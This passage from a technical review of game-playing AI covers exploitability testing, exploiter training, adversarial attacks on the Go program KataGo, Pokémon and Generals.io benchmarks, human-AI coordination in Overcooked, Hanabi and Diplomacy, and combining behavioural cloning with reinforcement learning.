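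In the broadest practical comparison, published at ICLR 2026, Rudolph and colleagues measured exploitability in five large games with hidden information. They tested deep-learning versions of fictitious play, double oracle and counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), and none outperformed generic policy gradient methods such as PPO. CFR, a standard method in computer poker, adds up how much better each alternative would have done at each decision, then favours the alternatives with the largest totals.

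This weakens a common reason for building the special methods, which was that ordinary self-play fails when information is hidden. It does not show that any self-play policy is safe from exploitation. The five games are small enough for a computer to work out an exact best response, while StarCraft II and Pokémon are far too big. In larger games, the main evidence for single learners comes from Ataraxos and the 2026 Generals.io agent, which beat the best human players without league training. Their records are mostly matches and ladder games, which are weaker tests of exploitability than an exact best response.

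### Four ways to test robustness

The simplest way to test agents against unfamiliar opponents is to use *held-out opponents*. Vinyals and colleagues trained a separate group of agents to follow particular human strategies and kept them out of the league. The main agents kept improving against them during training, which is good evidence that they learned more than how to beat the league's members. But this test covers only strategies the developers thought to include.

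*Open ladders* add strangers who choose their own strategies. On most ladders, though, each opponent meets the program only a few times and may not know that it is a program. AlphaStar played on StarCraft's ladder under anonymous accounts, and Vinyals and colleagues point out that its rating therefore does not measure how well it would do against people who played it repeatedly.

Ladder results are also noisy. Yu ran the Pokémon program PokaiTrainer for 142 best-of-three sets with one group of teams. It won 52 of the first 81 and 28 of the remaining 61. Yu checked the software and the opponents' ratings for a cause and found no explanation other than chance.

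*Adaptive humans* play many games in a row and look for a flaw in the agent. They can find strategies that no automated test would try, but they are slow, and few experts will play hundreds of games.

The harshest test is to train an *exploiter* by RL against a frozen copy of the agent. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, an exploiter that wins 70% of games and loses 30% averages 0.4 a game, so the agent's exploitability is at least 0.4. If the exploiter wins only half its games, the agent may be robust, or the exploiter may be too weak, for example because it was badly tuned or trained too briefly.

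Exploiters also become slower to train as the agent improves, because its weaknesses get harder to find. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, address this by using the frozen agent's own judgement. After each move that does not end the game, the exploiter receives

$$r - \alpha\gamma \max_a Q(s', a)$$

where $r$ is the normal reward, $\gamma$ the discount, $\alpha$ a small weight and $Q(s', a)$ the frozen agent's estimate of how well it will do after its reply $a$. The exploiter is thus rewarded for reaching positions that the agent considers bad for itself, without waiting for the end of the game. In tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and a boxing game, it learned faster than a standard exploiter with the same win/loss reward.

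In Connect Four, the opponent looked only three moves ahead, so its evaluations of positions were unreliable. An exploiter that relied on these evaluations alone lost most of its games. The method is likely to help least where the agent misjudges a position, and the agent's worst weaknesses often involve such errors.

### VGC-Bench: many methods, one Pokémon benchmark

VGC-Bench is the most complete public comparison of cloning, self-play and pool-based methods in one game. It uses the official doubles format of Pokémon, in which each player picks four of their six creatures for the battle and has two on the field at a time. The game has about $10^{139}$ possible teams, and the best strategy depends on both players' teams. The agents use teams from real tournaments instead of building their own.

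Angliss and colleagues compared eleven agents. One was a behavioural clone of human players. Three learned by RL from scratch, using self-play, fictitious play or double oracle, and three more used the same methods but started from the clone. The other four were three scripts and a small language model. The researchers' 2025 results give Elo ratings within the benchmark, based on 100 games for each pairing:

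| Training method | One team, from scratch | One team, from the clone | 30 teams, from scratch | 30 teams, from the clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 1681 | 1721 | 1508 | 1612 |
| Fictitious play | 1717 | 1768 | 1538 | 1647 |
| Double oracle | 1573 | 1627 | 1514 | 1642 |

The clone itself was rated 1463 with one team and 1361 with 30, well below the best script, at 1621 and 1544. Starting from the clone still helped every RL method. The benefit was 40 to 54 points with one team and 104 to 128 points with 30. Human games seem to be more useful when there is more to learn, at least for a fixed amount of practice. (Ratings for one team and for 30 teams come from separate pools, so only differences within a pool mean anything.)

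The one-team ratings also don't show that three of the agents beat each other in a cycle. Fictitious play from scratch beat its clone-started version in 83 of 100 games. The clone-started version beat double oracle from scratch in 83 of 100, and double oracle beat fictitious play from scratch in 62 of 100. The highest-rated agent, at 1768, lost heavily to an agent rated 51 points lower, although the ratings predicted that it would win about 57% of their games.

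For the version that appeared at the AAMAS conference in May 2026, Angliss and colleagues repeated the training with five different random seeds and played 1,000 games for most pairings. They trained the clone on more than 700,000 battles and did not filter them by rating. They also replaced Elo with Alpha-Rank, a method that ranks agents by simulating which ones would survive in an evolving population and can handle cycles. These are the ranks among all eleven agents, with ties:

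| Agent | 1 team | 4 teams | 16 teams | 64 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 8 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Self-play from scratch | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Fictitious play from scratch | 6 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Double oracle from scratch | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Clone, then self-play | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Clone, then fictitious play | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Clone, then double oracle | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Starting from the clone helped again, since the three clone-started agents took the top three places every time. Fictitious play lost its earlier lead to plain self-play from the clone, which came first in three of the four settings, although the researchers consider the differences between the clone-started agents negligible with four or more teams. Like Rudolph and colleagues' results, these give no sign that the pool-based methods are worth their added complexity.

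The benchmark may have held back fictitious play and double oracle by using only the last policy each method trained, while the theoretical guarantee applies to the mixture of all the policies. In rock-paper-scissors, the mixture after 30 rounds of fictitious play is nearly unexploitable, but the last policy always plays paper, so it always loses to scissors.

#### Familiar teams, unseen teams and exploiters

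Angliss and colleagues then took the best agent for each number of training teams and played them against each other. One test used a team that all the agents had practised with, and the other used 72 teams that none of them had. The table gives the results of the agent that trained on 64 teams:

| Opponent trained on | Wins with the familiar team | Wins with unseen teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1 team | 30.2% | 66.9% |
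| 4 teams | 32.8% | 57.8% |
| 16 teams | 35.6% | 56.4% |

Training on more teams made the agent play worse with any one of them but better with teams it had not trained on. It probably played worse partly because training on 64 teams gave it less practice with each. The researchers also suspect that a network without search cannot store enough knowledge about how all the creatures and moves interact.

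The 2025 results showed the same trade-off less clearly. With the familiar team, the one-team agent won 79, 83 and 92 of 100 games against agents trained on 3, 10 and 30 teams. With only four unseen teams, the gains from training on more teams were uneven. The 30-team agent won 67 of 100 games against each of the one-team and three-team agents, but only 45 against the ten-team agent, and the three-team agent did slightly worse than the one-team agent. The later test used 72 teams and gave steadier results, though those teams were not completely unfamiliar. Their average similarity to the training teams was about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a few were nearly identical to teams in training.

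Better results with unseen teams did not protect agents from exploiters. In 2025, the researchers trained exploiters that started from the clone, and after 3 million steps these won about 100% of games against the best agent of every team count. In 2026, they also trained exploiters that started from random play. These also approached 100% in almost all cases. The one-team agent resisted them noticeably better, but the exploiter that started from the clone still beat it almost every time. Testing only exploiters that started from random play would therefore have made the one-team agent look much more robust than it was.

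Human players also found weaknesses. Three people each played five games in a row against the best one-team agent, with unlimited thinking time and instructions to look for a way to exploit it. The agent won all five games against an intermediate player and two against an advanced player. It also won against Aaron Traylor, a regional champion who had competed several times at the World Championships. The testers reported that the agent started strongly but played noticeably worse in certain situations, and that good players could adapt and beat it after enough games. Five games per person are too few for precise estimates, but the pattern fits the exploiter results.

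### Superhuman Go programs and their blind spot

The superhuman Go program KataGo, which learned mainly by self-play, lost nearly every game to the opponents that Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained, so a lack of skill cannot explain its losses. It could still explain the weaknesses of Pokémon agents, which are not yet superhuman.

"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" trained an opponent by reinforcement learning to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, a Go program that learned by self-play. The opponent could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. In the most effective attack, the opponent encourages KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. The attacking program loses to human amateurs. A member of the research team who plays Go learned the attack and beat KataGo without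 help from a computer.

Self-play did little to correct KataGo's misjudgment of ring-shaped groups of stones. Neither copy of the program tried to surround these groups, so misjudging them hardly affected its results in training.

KataGo's developers then added positions of this kind to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

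- training on hand-made positions that contain the attack;
- repeated rounds in which researchers train a new attacker and then train the Go program against it;
- replacing KataGo's type of network with a transformer.

Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three. Most of the reliable attacks were new versions of the same ring trick. The second defence resembles AlphaStar's use of main exploiters. Its failure suggests that a few rounds of finding and fixing weaknesses can teach a program to handle particular attacks without teaching it the general idea behind them.

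### Searching for an equilibrium during play

Another approach calculates a hard-to-exploit mixture of moves for each decision during the game. Yu's PokaiTrainer does this in the same Pokémon format as VGC-Bench. At each turn, it considers possible choices for both players, estimates the likely results, and scores the resulting positions with a value network. It then runs CFR on the table of scores to get a probability for each of its moves, and picks a move at random using those probabilities.

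Yu compared this with a simpler search, decoupled UCT, in which each side keeps trying the moves that have scored well so far, then plays the one it tried most. With the same network, the two versions were almost equal. The simpler search won 51.7% of 2,048 games, so ordinary matches gave no reason to prefer the equilibrium.

Yu then tested both versions against an *informed local best response*. On each turn, this opponent sees the exact probabilities with which the agent will choose its move, and also the information that is normally hidden from the agent. It picks the reply that scores highest against those probabilities, but it does not see which move the agent actually draws. It won these shares of 256 games in each case:

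| How the agent picks its move | Against CFR | Against the simpler search |
|---|---|---|
| Draws from the full calculated mixture | 49.6% | 83.6% |
| Draws from a sharpened mixture | 52.3% | 72.7% |
| Always plays the most likely move | 77.7% | 74.6% |

Much of the agent's protection came from choosing its moves with some randomness. When it always played its most likely move, even the CFR version lost more than three quarters of its games. On the public ladder, PokaiTrainer used a sharpened mixture, which squares the probabilities and rescales them, so a 60–40 choice becomes 69–31. Sharpening reduced performance only slightly, and the range of uncertainty for the result includes 50%.

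This test covers much less than the exploiters in VGC-Bench did. The opponent searched for the best reply one turn at a time and scored positions with the agent's own tables, so it could not aim for positions that the agent misjudges. Yu reports that the value network is too optimistic early in the game, and such an opponent would miss this kind of error. The opponent also copied the agent's choices when picking creatures before the battle and replacing fainted ones, and all games used 16 chosen teams.

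The tables also contain only some of the possible moves. In recorded ladder games, the agent had considered the human's actual pair of moves on 64% of the turns that Yu could check. The result shows that the search finds a sound mixture within the choices it considers. No one has tested whether an exploiter trained over whole games could beat PokaiTrainer.

On the public ladder, PokaiTrainer played people with an average rating of about 1320. Its own rating mostly stayed between 1350 and 1400 and briefly peaked at 1492, which put it in the format's top 500. It needed search to play at this level, because the network alone lost to a simple program that looks one turn ahead and counts material.

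Over three ladder runs, the agent won 53% of first games, 51% of second games and 62% of third games, so there is no sign that opponents learned to exploit it during a set. Three games give them little time to find a flaw, though. Yu also let players challenge the agent privately. The most persistent player played 72 games, and the agent won 27 of the first 36 and 21 of the last 36. The next most persistent played 34, and the agent won 10 of the first 17 and 12 of the last 17. These are too few games to tell whether a determined human could learn to beat it.

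## Playing with people: cooperation, alliances and human-like style

A human teammate whose habits differ from those of an agent's training partners can accidentally cause as bad a result as an exploiter, which has to search for the agent's weakness.

### Why equilibrium play stops being safe

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy is safe with any opponent, because the opponent's mistakes can only help the player. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two tiny games to show that this may not hold when the players share a score. In the competitive game, the program picks a branch worth 3 points against a perfect opponent, and gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it picks a branch worth 8 points if the human continues correctly, but the human makes a mistake and both players get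 1.

Equilibria of two-player zero-sum games are also interchangeable. If two players have learned different equilibria, their policies still form an equilibrium together. Cooperative games and games with three or more players don't have this property in general.

One kitchen in Carroll and colleagues' experiments is a narrow ring where two cooks block each other if they walk in opposite directions. Suppose a pair delivers 10 soups if their directions match and none if they clash. If a self-play learner starts out walking clockwise 51% of the time, clockwise earns 5.1 soups on average with a copy of itself and anticlockwise earns 4.9. Training favours clockwise, which widens the difference until the agent always walks clockwise. Another training run may start at 49% and end up always walking anticlockwise.

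Both agents deliver 10 soups with a copy of themselves, and both have a Nash gap of zero. If each direction is equally likely to emerge from training, two agents trained apart match half the time, so they average

$$\tfrac12 \times 10 + \tfrac12 \times 0 = 5$$

Now suppose that 80% of people walk clockwise:

| Agent | Soups with a copy of itself | Soups with a person |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play, learned clockwise | 10 | 8 |
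| Self-play, learned anticlockwise | 10 | 2 |
| Clone of the people | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Best response to the clone | 10 | 8 |

The clone walks anticlockwise a fifth of the time, as people do, and makes fewer soups as a result. An agent trained to work with the clone always walks clockwise. An agent that watched its partner and walked the same way would do even better, making close to 10 soups with any partner.

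A choice like this, which works only because both players make it, is a *convention*. Complicated games involve many conventions. If a game needed ten independent conventions with two equally good options each, two agents trained apart would agree on all ten only once in 1,024 pairings on average. Researchers measure this problem with *cross-play*, pairing agents from separate training runs. *Zero-shot coordination* means doing well with an unfamiliar partner without practicing together.

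### Overcooked: a cloned partner or a varied group

Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks fill a pot with three onions, wait for the soup, and serve it for a shared reward. They recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens. They then split the recordings in half and trained a separate model on each half to imitate the players, using one as a training partner and the other as a stand-in for a human in the tests.

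The main agent began with self-play, and the researchers then gradually replaced its partner with the training clone. For comparison, they trained other agents by self-play alone or in a small population. These agents scored very well when paired with themselves, but with the human stand-in they scored much worse and struggled to match a plain clone. The main agent did best with the stand-in.

The researchers then recruited 60 people online and gave each person one type of agent as a partner in all five kitchens. The clone-trained agent outscored the self-play and population agents in three kitchens and roughly equalled the better of them in the other two. It sometimes did better with a person than two people did together. Its advantage was smaller than in the simulated tests, perhaps because people, unlike the simulated stand-in, learn to work around an inflexible partner. In the ring kitchen,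 self-play agents kept walking into their human partners until the humans moved aside.

This does not prove that the human data mattered. A clone behaves more randomly than a self-play partner, so the agent may have benefited simply from more varied practice. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, but Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, showed that variety alone can achieve a lot. Their method, *fictitious co-play*, has two stages:

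1. Train 32 agents by self-play, each from different random starting weights. Save three versions of each: untrained, half-trained and fully trained.
2. Freeze these 96 partners and train a new agent to work well with all of them.

Partners trained from different starting weights develop different conventions, and their half-trained versions play like weaker players. Including the half-trained and untrained versions in training more than doubled the agent's score with an unfamiliar partner, a model trained to copy human players. The agent delivered 10.6 soups a game, compared with 4.7 for an agent trained only with the finished partners. Increasing the pool from 4 to 32 starting agents raised the score from 8.4 to 10.6 soups, but a pool of 128 gave only 10.8.

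Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people play 20 one-minute games each with a mixture of agents, paying them 10 cents per soup delivered. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered the most soups on average, and people preferred it to every alternative, including an agent trained with a clone. People also preferred the clone-trained agent to one trained in a population, although both delivered about the same number of soups, so people cared about something besides the score.

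This study had only five recorded human games per kitchen for its clone, and it reserved half of that data for testing. The result therefore shows that training with varied partners can work better than relying on a very small set of human games, but it doesn't show whether the same holds for a large set.

Training with varied partners also leaves out some human preferences, because the partners all learn from the same reward. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example in which cooks can make onion or tomato soup, but one person wants to use only tomatoes. The fictitious co-play agent ignored this preference and added onions to the tomatoes, which made the soup worthless.

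### Hanabi: removing arbitrary conventions

The card game Hanabi depends on conventions between players, while Overcooked has few. Players score up to 25 points by building five coloured stacks of cards in order, and three mistakes end the game. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own. Hints about another player's cards are limited and may name only a colour or a number, so experienced players give them extra meanings.

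Agents trained by self-play also invent extra meanings for hints. In one pair studied in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020), one agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner, from a separate training run, took it to mean "play your second card".

Their remedy, *other-play*, removes conventions that rest on arbitrary labels. They introduce it with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the 1-point levers. But strangers have no way to agree on which of the nine to pick, so choosing among them at random scores about 0.11 points on average. The tenth lever is the only one that strangers can single out, and if both choose it they score 0.9.

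Other-play finds this choice by changing what training maximises:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\; J\bigl(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)\bigr)$$

Here $J$ is the team's expected score, $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' policies, and $\phi$ is a relabelling drawn at random from the set $\Phi$ of relabellings that leave the game unchanged. Swapping the colours in Hanabi is one such relabelling, so each player sees the colours under a different random relabelling in every training game. If one player uses a red hint to mean "play your newest card", the partner may see the hint as blue, and the code fails.

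Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each method, varying the network's design and the random starting weights, and paired them in every combination:

| Training method | Score with own training partner | Score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play, also predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| The same, with other-play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

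The self-play scores are nearly identical, so they give no hint of the enormous differences in cross-play. (For the same reason, the record Hanabi scores of Ataraxos, which come from self-play, do not show how it would do with a stranger.)

Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. The other-play teams averaged 15.75 points and the self-play teams 9.15. Three mistakes ended the game early in 45% of games with the other-play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. The difference is clear for such a small test, but 15.75 is still a modest score.

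Other-play needs a designer to list the game's symmetries, and it removes only the conventions that depend on them. One of the agents learned to use a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and other-play does not remove this convention because relabelling the colours leaves it unchanged. The method also does not help in the ring kitchen if the cooks must commit to a direction in advance, because the two directions are mirror images and there is no distinct option, like the 0.9 lever, for both cooks to choose.

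### Diplomacy: alliances among seven players

In Diplomacy, players need shared conventions but are also rivals. All seven give their orders at the same time, and in the "no-press" version they cannot send messages, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without any human games. DORA was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy. In the full game, an agent built from human games did extremely badly against six copies of DORA, but a single DORA also did worse than the six human-based agents it played against. This is what one would expect if DORA and the human-based agents had settled on different equilibria. In six-player poker, by contrast, self-play had produced a program that beat top professionals.

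Starting the same method from a clone produced an agent that beat several earlier human-based programs by a wide margin, but its policy still drifted away from human conventions during self-play. An alternative is to use the human data during play as well. The program in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* combined a clone with a one-step search and reached the top 2% of players on a popular Diplomacy website in 2020.

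Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, made the link to human play explicit with a method called piKL. During search, each player $i$ maximises

$$\tilde u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

where $u_i$ is the expected reward, $\tau_i$ is a policy cloned from human games, and $\lambda$ is the weight on staying close to it. The *KL divergence* $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two probability distributions differ:

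$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau) = \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

It is zero when the policies are identical and grows quickly when $\pi$ often picks a move that people almost never make. After a long search, the policy approaches

$$\pi_i(a) \;\propto\; \tau_i(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

where $Q(a)$ is the average reward of move $a$ in the search. As an example, take three moves. People play A 70% of the time, B 29% and C 1%. The search values A at 0 and both B and C at 0.1. The weight then has these effects:

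| Weight $\lambda$ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 70% | 29% | 1% |
| 1 | 68% | 31% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 46% | 52% | 2% |
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 96.7% | 3.3% |

A large weight $\lambda$ reproduces the clone, and a small one finds the better moves. B and C are equally good, but at every weight above zero B remains 29 times as likely as C because of the human games. Self-play in the ring kitchen lacks this information about which of two equally good moves people choose. If $\lambda$ were zero, the agent would have no reason to prefer B.

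Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) report that piKL predicted human Diplomacy moves at least as well as a plain clone and played much better. They then changed the search to draw $\lambda$ from a range of values instead of fixing it, because some people stick to common moves more closely than others. They also gave the agent a lower $\lambda$ for its own final choice than for the other players. It therefore models its opponents as playing like people and chooses a strong reply, like the ring-kitchen agent that always walks clockwise because most people do.

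They also used this search inside self-play, so that the agent's value estimates came from games among human-like players. The resulting agent, Diplodocus, played in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, and nobody knew which player was which. Two versions of Diplodocus had the highest average scores of the 48 participants who played more than two games, and they ranked first and third by Elo rating. Unlike most of the evidence on cooperation, this result comes from a large test with people.

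### One test for all the methods

By 2025, researchers had used so many games and test partners that they could not easily compare methods. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues built a common test for Hanabi in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025). They collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from the website hanab.live and used them to train human-like test partners. They released only 3,079 games and kept the test partners on their own server so nobody could train against them.

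A clone alone made a poor partner. In three-player games, the two clones scored zero 66% and 76% of the time, because three mistakes cost a team all its points in this test. The researchers therefore continued training by self-play with a penalty for leaving human play:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1 - \lambda)\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}} + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{clone}} \,\|\, \pi)$$

Training minimises this loss. A $\lambda$ of 0 gives ordinary self-play, and a $\lambda$ of 1 only copies the clone. After this training, the partners scored zero in fewer than 0.4% of games, but they matched human play slightly less well. In two-player games, they predicted 63% of human moves, 3 and 8 percentage points lower than the clones they started from.

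Most methods then played 1,000 games with the test partners. The methods that use human data had only the released games:

| Method | Uses human games | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | No | 21.04 | Not tested |
| RL with a cloned partner (Carroll and colleagues' method) | Yes | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious co-play | No | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-play | No | 13.91 | 12.87 |
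| Human-regularised RL | Yes | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Self-play | No | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| Clone | Yes | 2.12 | 3.31 |

Off-belief learning (2021), the best method for two-player Hanabi, used no human games. It first trains an agent to take hints literally, then builds conventions from there in stages. Its success suggests that many human conventions in Hanabi follow from what a hint literally reveals, so an agent can learn compatible ones without training on human games.

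Fictitious co-play did much worse here than in Overcooked, even though its pool of partners was larger (144 saved versions of 36 agents). Strouse and colleagues had warned that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large pool.

The clone was far more useful as a training partner than as a player. It scored 2.12 itself, but an agent trained alongside a clone of the same games scored 19.41. The amount of human data also mattered. When Dizdarević and colleagues trained an agent alongside a clone of the entire collection, it scored 22.59 with two players and 18.80 with three, close to the 22.76 and 20.86 that the test partners scored with each other.

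The test's partners are programs that the researchers have not yet checked in games with people. All the recorded games follow one community's strategies, the H-group conventions, and players who have never read those conventions might rank the methods differently.

### Language models as partners

Large language models are trained on a great deal of human writing, including advice on games. Dizdarević and colleagues tested the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in 100 games. With two players it scored 5.43, or 9.91 when its instructions described the H-group conventions. With three players it scored over 14 with or without that description, more than any of the trained methods.

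In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 language models in teams of two to five, with 40 games per model. The best averaged about 15 to 18 points, below the 18 to 23 of experienced people. The scoring was more lenient than in the 2025 challenge, because a team that made three mistakes kept its points. The models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, were from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

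When Ramesh and colleagues paired different language models, the mixed teams scored between what the weaker and the stronger model achieved with copies of themselves. Hu and colleagues' self-play agents, by contrast, fell from 24 points to 2.5 when they changed partners. Language models probably cooperate better with new partners because they learn from similar human texts and so interpret hints similarly.

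### Human-like play as the goal

Sometimes a developer wants an agent that plays like a person, whether or not this helps it win. Players may enjoy such an opponent more, and a studio testing a new level wants to know how its customers will play it. A reward for winning is the same whether the agent aims smoothly and hesitantly, as a person might, or with inhuman reflexes, so reinforcement learning will favor whichever wins more often.

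Spick, Bradley and colleagues (2024), in *Behavioural Cloning in VizDoom*, measured the difference in the shooter Doom. They recorded 41 matches among ten people, about 541,000 frames in all, and trained clones on them. They also trained agents by reinforcement learning in a population of four, with 2.5 billion frames each. The RL agents played better overall. The researchers then compared how people and agents moved the camera, using the Wasserstein distance, which is how far one would have to shift one set of values, on average, to turn it into the other. Smaller numbers mean more similar movement:

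| Camera movement | Distance between people and clone | Distance between people and RL agent |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.021 | 0.141 |
| Acceleration | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| Jerk (change in acceleration) | 0.026 | 0.057 |

People mostly keep the camera still or turn it slowly, and so did the clone. The RL agent often turned at the maximum speed its controls allowed, which helped it aim quickly. Part of the difference comes from the controls, because the RL agent had to choose from a fixed set of turning speeds while people used a mouse. The comparison covers only the camera, and the RL agents moved around the map much as the best human players did, heading for the centre and using pillars as cover.

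Cloning also let the researchers choose whose style to copy. A clone of one cautious player averaged 7.8 kills and 7.6 deaths a game, and a clone of an aggressive player averaged 9.2 kills and 10.9 deaths. To get both styles from reinforcement learning, a designer would have to work out one reward for caution and another for aggression.

The best-known example in chess is Maia, a neural network that the website Lichess introduced in 2021. It learned from online games to predict the move a person would make, with separate versions for different rating levels. Maia-2, from 2024, covers all levels with one network that takes the players' ratings as an input. A beginner can practise against the mistakes that other beginners typically make. A program trained only to win does not learn to make those mistakes, and adding random errors to weaken it produces different mistakes.

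It is less clear that people enjoy human-like opponents more. *Mirror Mode*, a master's thesis from Leiden University (Smid, 2025), tested this in a simplified version of the strategy game Fire Emblem Heroes. Players first faced the game's standard enemies, then enemies trained with a mixture of cloning, adversarial imitation and reinforcement learning to copy either their own strategy or another participant's. Players rated the copying enemies somewhat higher on satisfaction, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment was a weak test of the idea because the copies showed signs of the players' defensive habits but did not reproduce their attacks.

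Game studios use testing to learn how all kinds of customers will play, including confused and careless ones, and an agent trained to imitate skilled volunteers cannot show that. Luo and colleagues concluded in their 2026 survey that automated testing that represents real players is still less well established than automated game playing. They also cite evidence that human and automated testers can expose different faults, so a studio that relied on only one could miss some.

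## Combining demonstrations with reinforcement learning

Cloning gives an agent human habits at low cost, and reinforcement learning (RL) can make it stronger than the humans it copied, so many developers use both. Most train a clone and then continue training the same network with RL. Some also keep using the human games during RL, and others apply RL to the recorded games without playing any new ones.

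### Starting from a clone

An agent can only learn from rewards that it reaches. In full-size Generals.io, an agent that moves at random almost never captures a base, but one first trained to imitate human players can, so it has wins and losses to learn from as soon as reinforcement learning begins.

A plain clone has no value network, though, and most RL methods need one to evaluate moves. If that network starts from random weights, its first estimates are noise, and training on them could damage the clone. To guard against this, Ouyang and colleagues trained only the value network of Player-1, their game-playing model from October 2026, for five rounds before updating its policy with RL.

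For the Generals.io agent of 2025, Straka and Schmid measured what each step after cloning added. They compared four versions, each with one more ingredient than the last:

1. The clone of human games was narrow and easy to exploit.
2. The self-play version continued from the clone with PPO.
3. The shaped version also received bonuses for land, army and castles.
4. The population version trained against its three most recent predecessors. Whenever a new agent won 45% of its games against them, it replaced the oldest.

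A 45% win rate was enough because the predecessors always played their most likely move, while the learner sampled its moves at random. When both sides played their most likely moves, the same agent won about 55%. Straka and Schmid did not let the predecessors sample their moves because sampling led to occasional blunders, which new agents learned to exploit instead of playing soundly.

Each pair of versions played 2,000 games:

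| Version | Wins against the clone | Wins against self-play | Wins against shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 68.8% | | 28.1% |
| Shaped | 73.6% | 71.9% | |
| Population | 73.6% | 78.4% | 70.2% |

The population version beat the shaped one in 70.2% of games but did no better against the clone, so results against the clone are a poor measure of progress beyond it. Although the clone was easy to exploit, it won more than a quarter of its games against every later version. A likely reason is that those versions trained mostly against later versions of themselves, so they had little chance to learn the clone's weaknesses.

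The population version reached the top 25 on the public ladder but beat top-five players in only about 10% of games. It sometimes got stuck in dead ends between mountains, or kept following one kind of plan, such as capturing castles while under attack.

The 2026 successor to the 2025 Generals.io agent learned without human games and won 22 of 23 games against it. The successor also had a transformer in place of a convolutional network, a longer record of the opponent's land and army, a much faster simulator and far more training. The result shows that superhuman play in Generals.io does not require human games. Because so much else changed, the result does not show whether the cloned start held the 2025 agent back or whether one would have helped the 2026 agent. Straka and colleagues used a curriculum instead of a cloned start to reach the first rewards. In VGC-Bench's controlled comparison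 on Pokémon, cloned starts raised the rating of every RL method.

### Fine-tuning models of video games

A curriculum is harder to design for Minecraft, where random play almost never collects even one log. The clone that Baker and colleagues trained on video could collect logs, but it built an average of 0.19 crafting tables in an hour, compared with 5.44 for skilled hired players.

After further training on narrower sets of recordings, such as videos of the first minutes in a new world, the agent learned to make stone tools, which takes skilled players about 2.3 minutes. Fine-tuning by RL brought the largest gain. The agent learned to make diamond tools, which takes a skilled player more than 20 minutes, or about 24,000 actions. No program had done this before 2022.

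Player-1 applies the same sequence to many games at once. Ouyang and colleagues collected 6,044 recordings from 172 games, totalling only 16.4 hours of play, and converted them to a common set of keyboard and mouse actions. A language model wrote a goal for each recording and a short reason for each action. The researchers trained two general image-and-text models on this material, with 9 billion and 35 billion parameters.

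Both models then practised in 16 simple games, for 200 rounds of 256 short episodes. The colours, camera, layout and sensitivity of the controls varied between episodes, so the models could not rely on the details of one version. The games award points on different scales, so the training program rescaled the advantages separately for each game to keep games with large scores from dominating the updates.

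The main test consisted of 300 Minecraft tasks. Minecraft was not among the practice games, although the demonstrations included some Minecraft recordings.

| Stage | Tasks completed, smaller model | Tasks completed, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.2% | 7.8% |
| After demonstrations | 10.5% | 23.4% |
| After RL | 38.3% | 41.0% |

The best rival model completed 23.3%. Nearly all of the gain from RL came in combat. The smaller model's success rate rose from 12.5% to 52.3% on fighting tasks, but only from 6.6% to 10.4% on gathering tasks, probably because seven of the 16 practice games involve aiming or fighting.

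The smaller model did much better with both demonstrations and RL than with only one of them. On 100 of the tasks, it completed 17.7% after demonstrations alone, 16.7% after RL alone and 51.7% after both. Without demonstrations, it struggled to coordinate the controls. Practising in a wider range of games also helped, as the model completed 39.3% of the tasks after practising in two games and 51.7% after the same total number of episodes spread across all 16.

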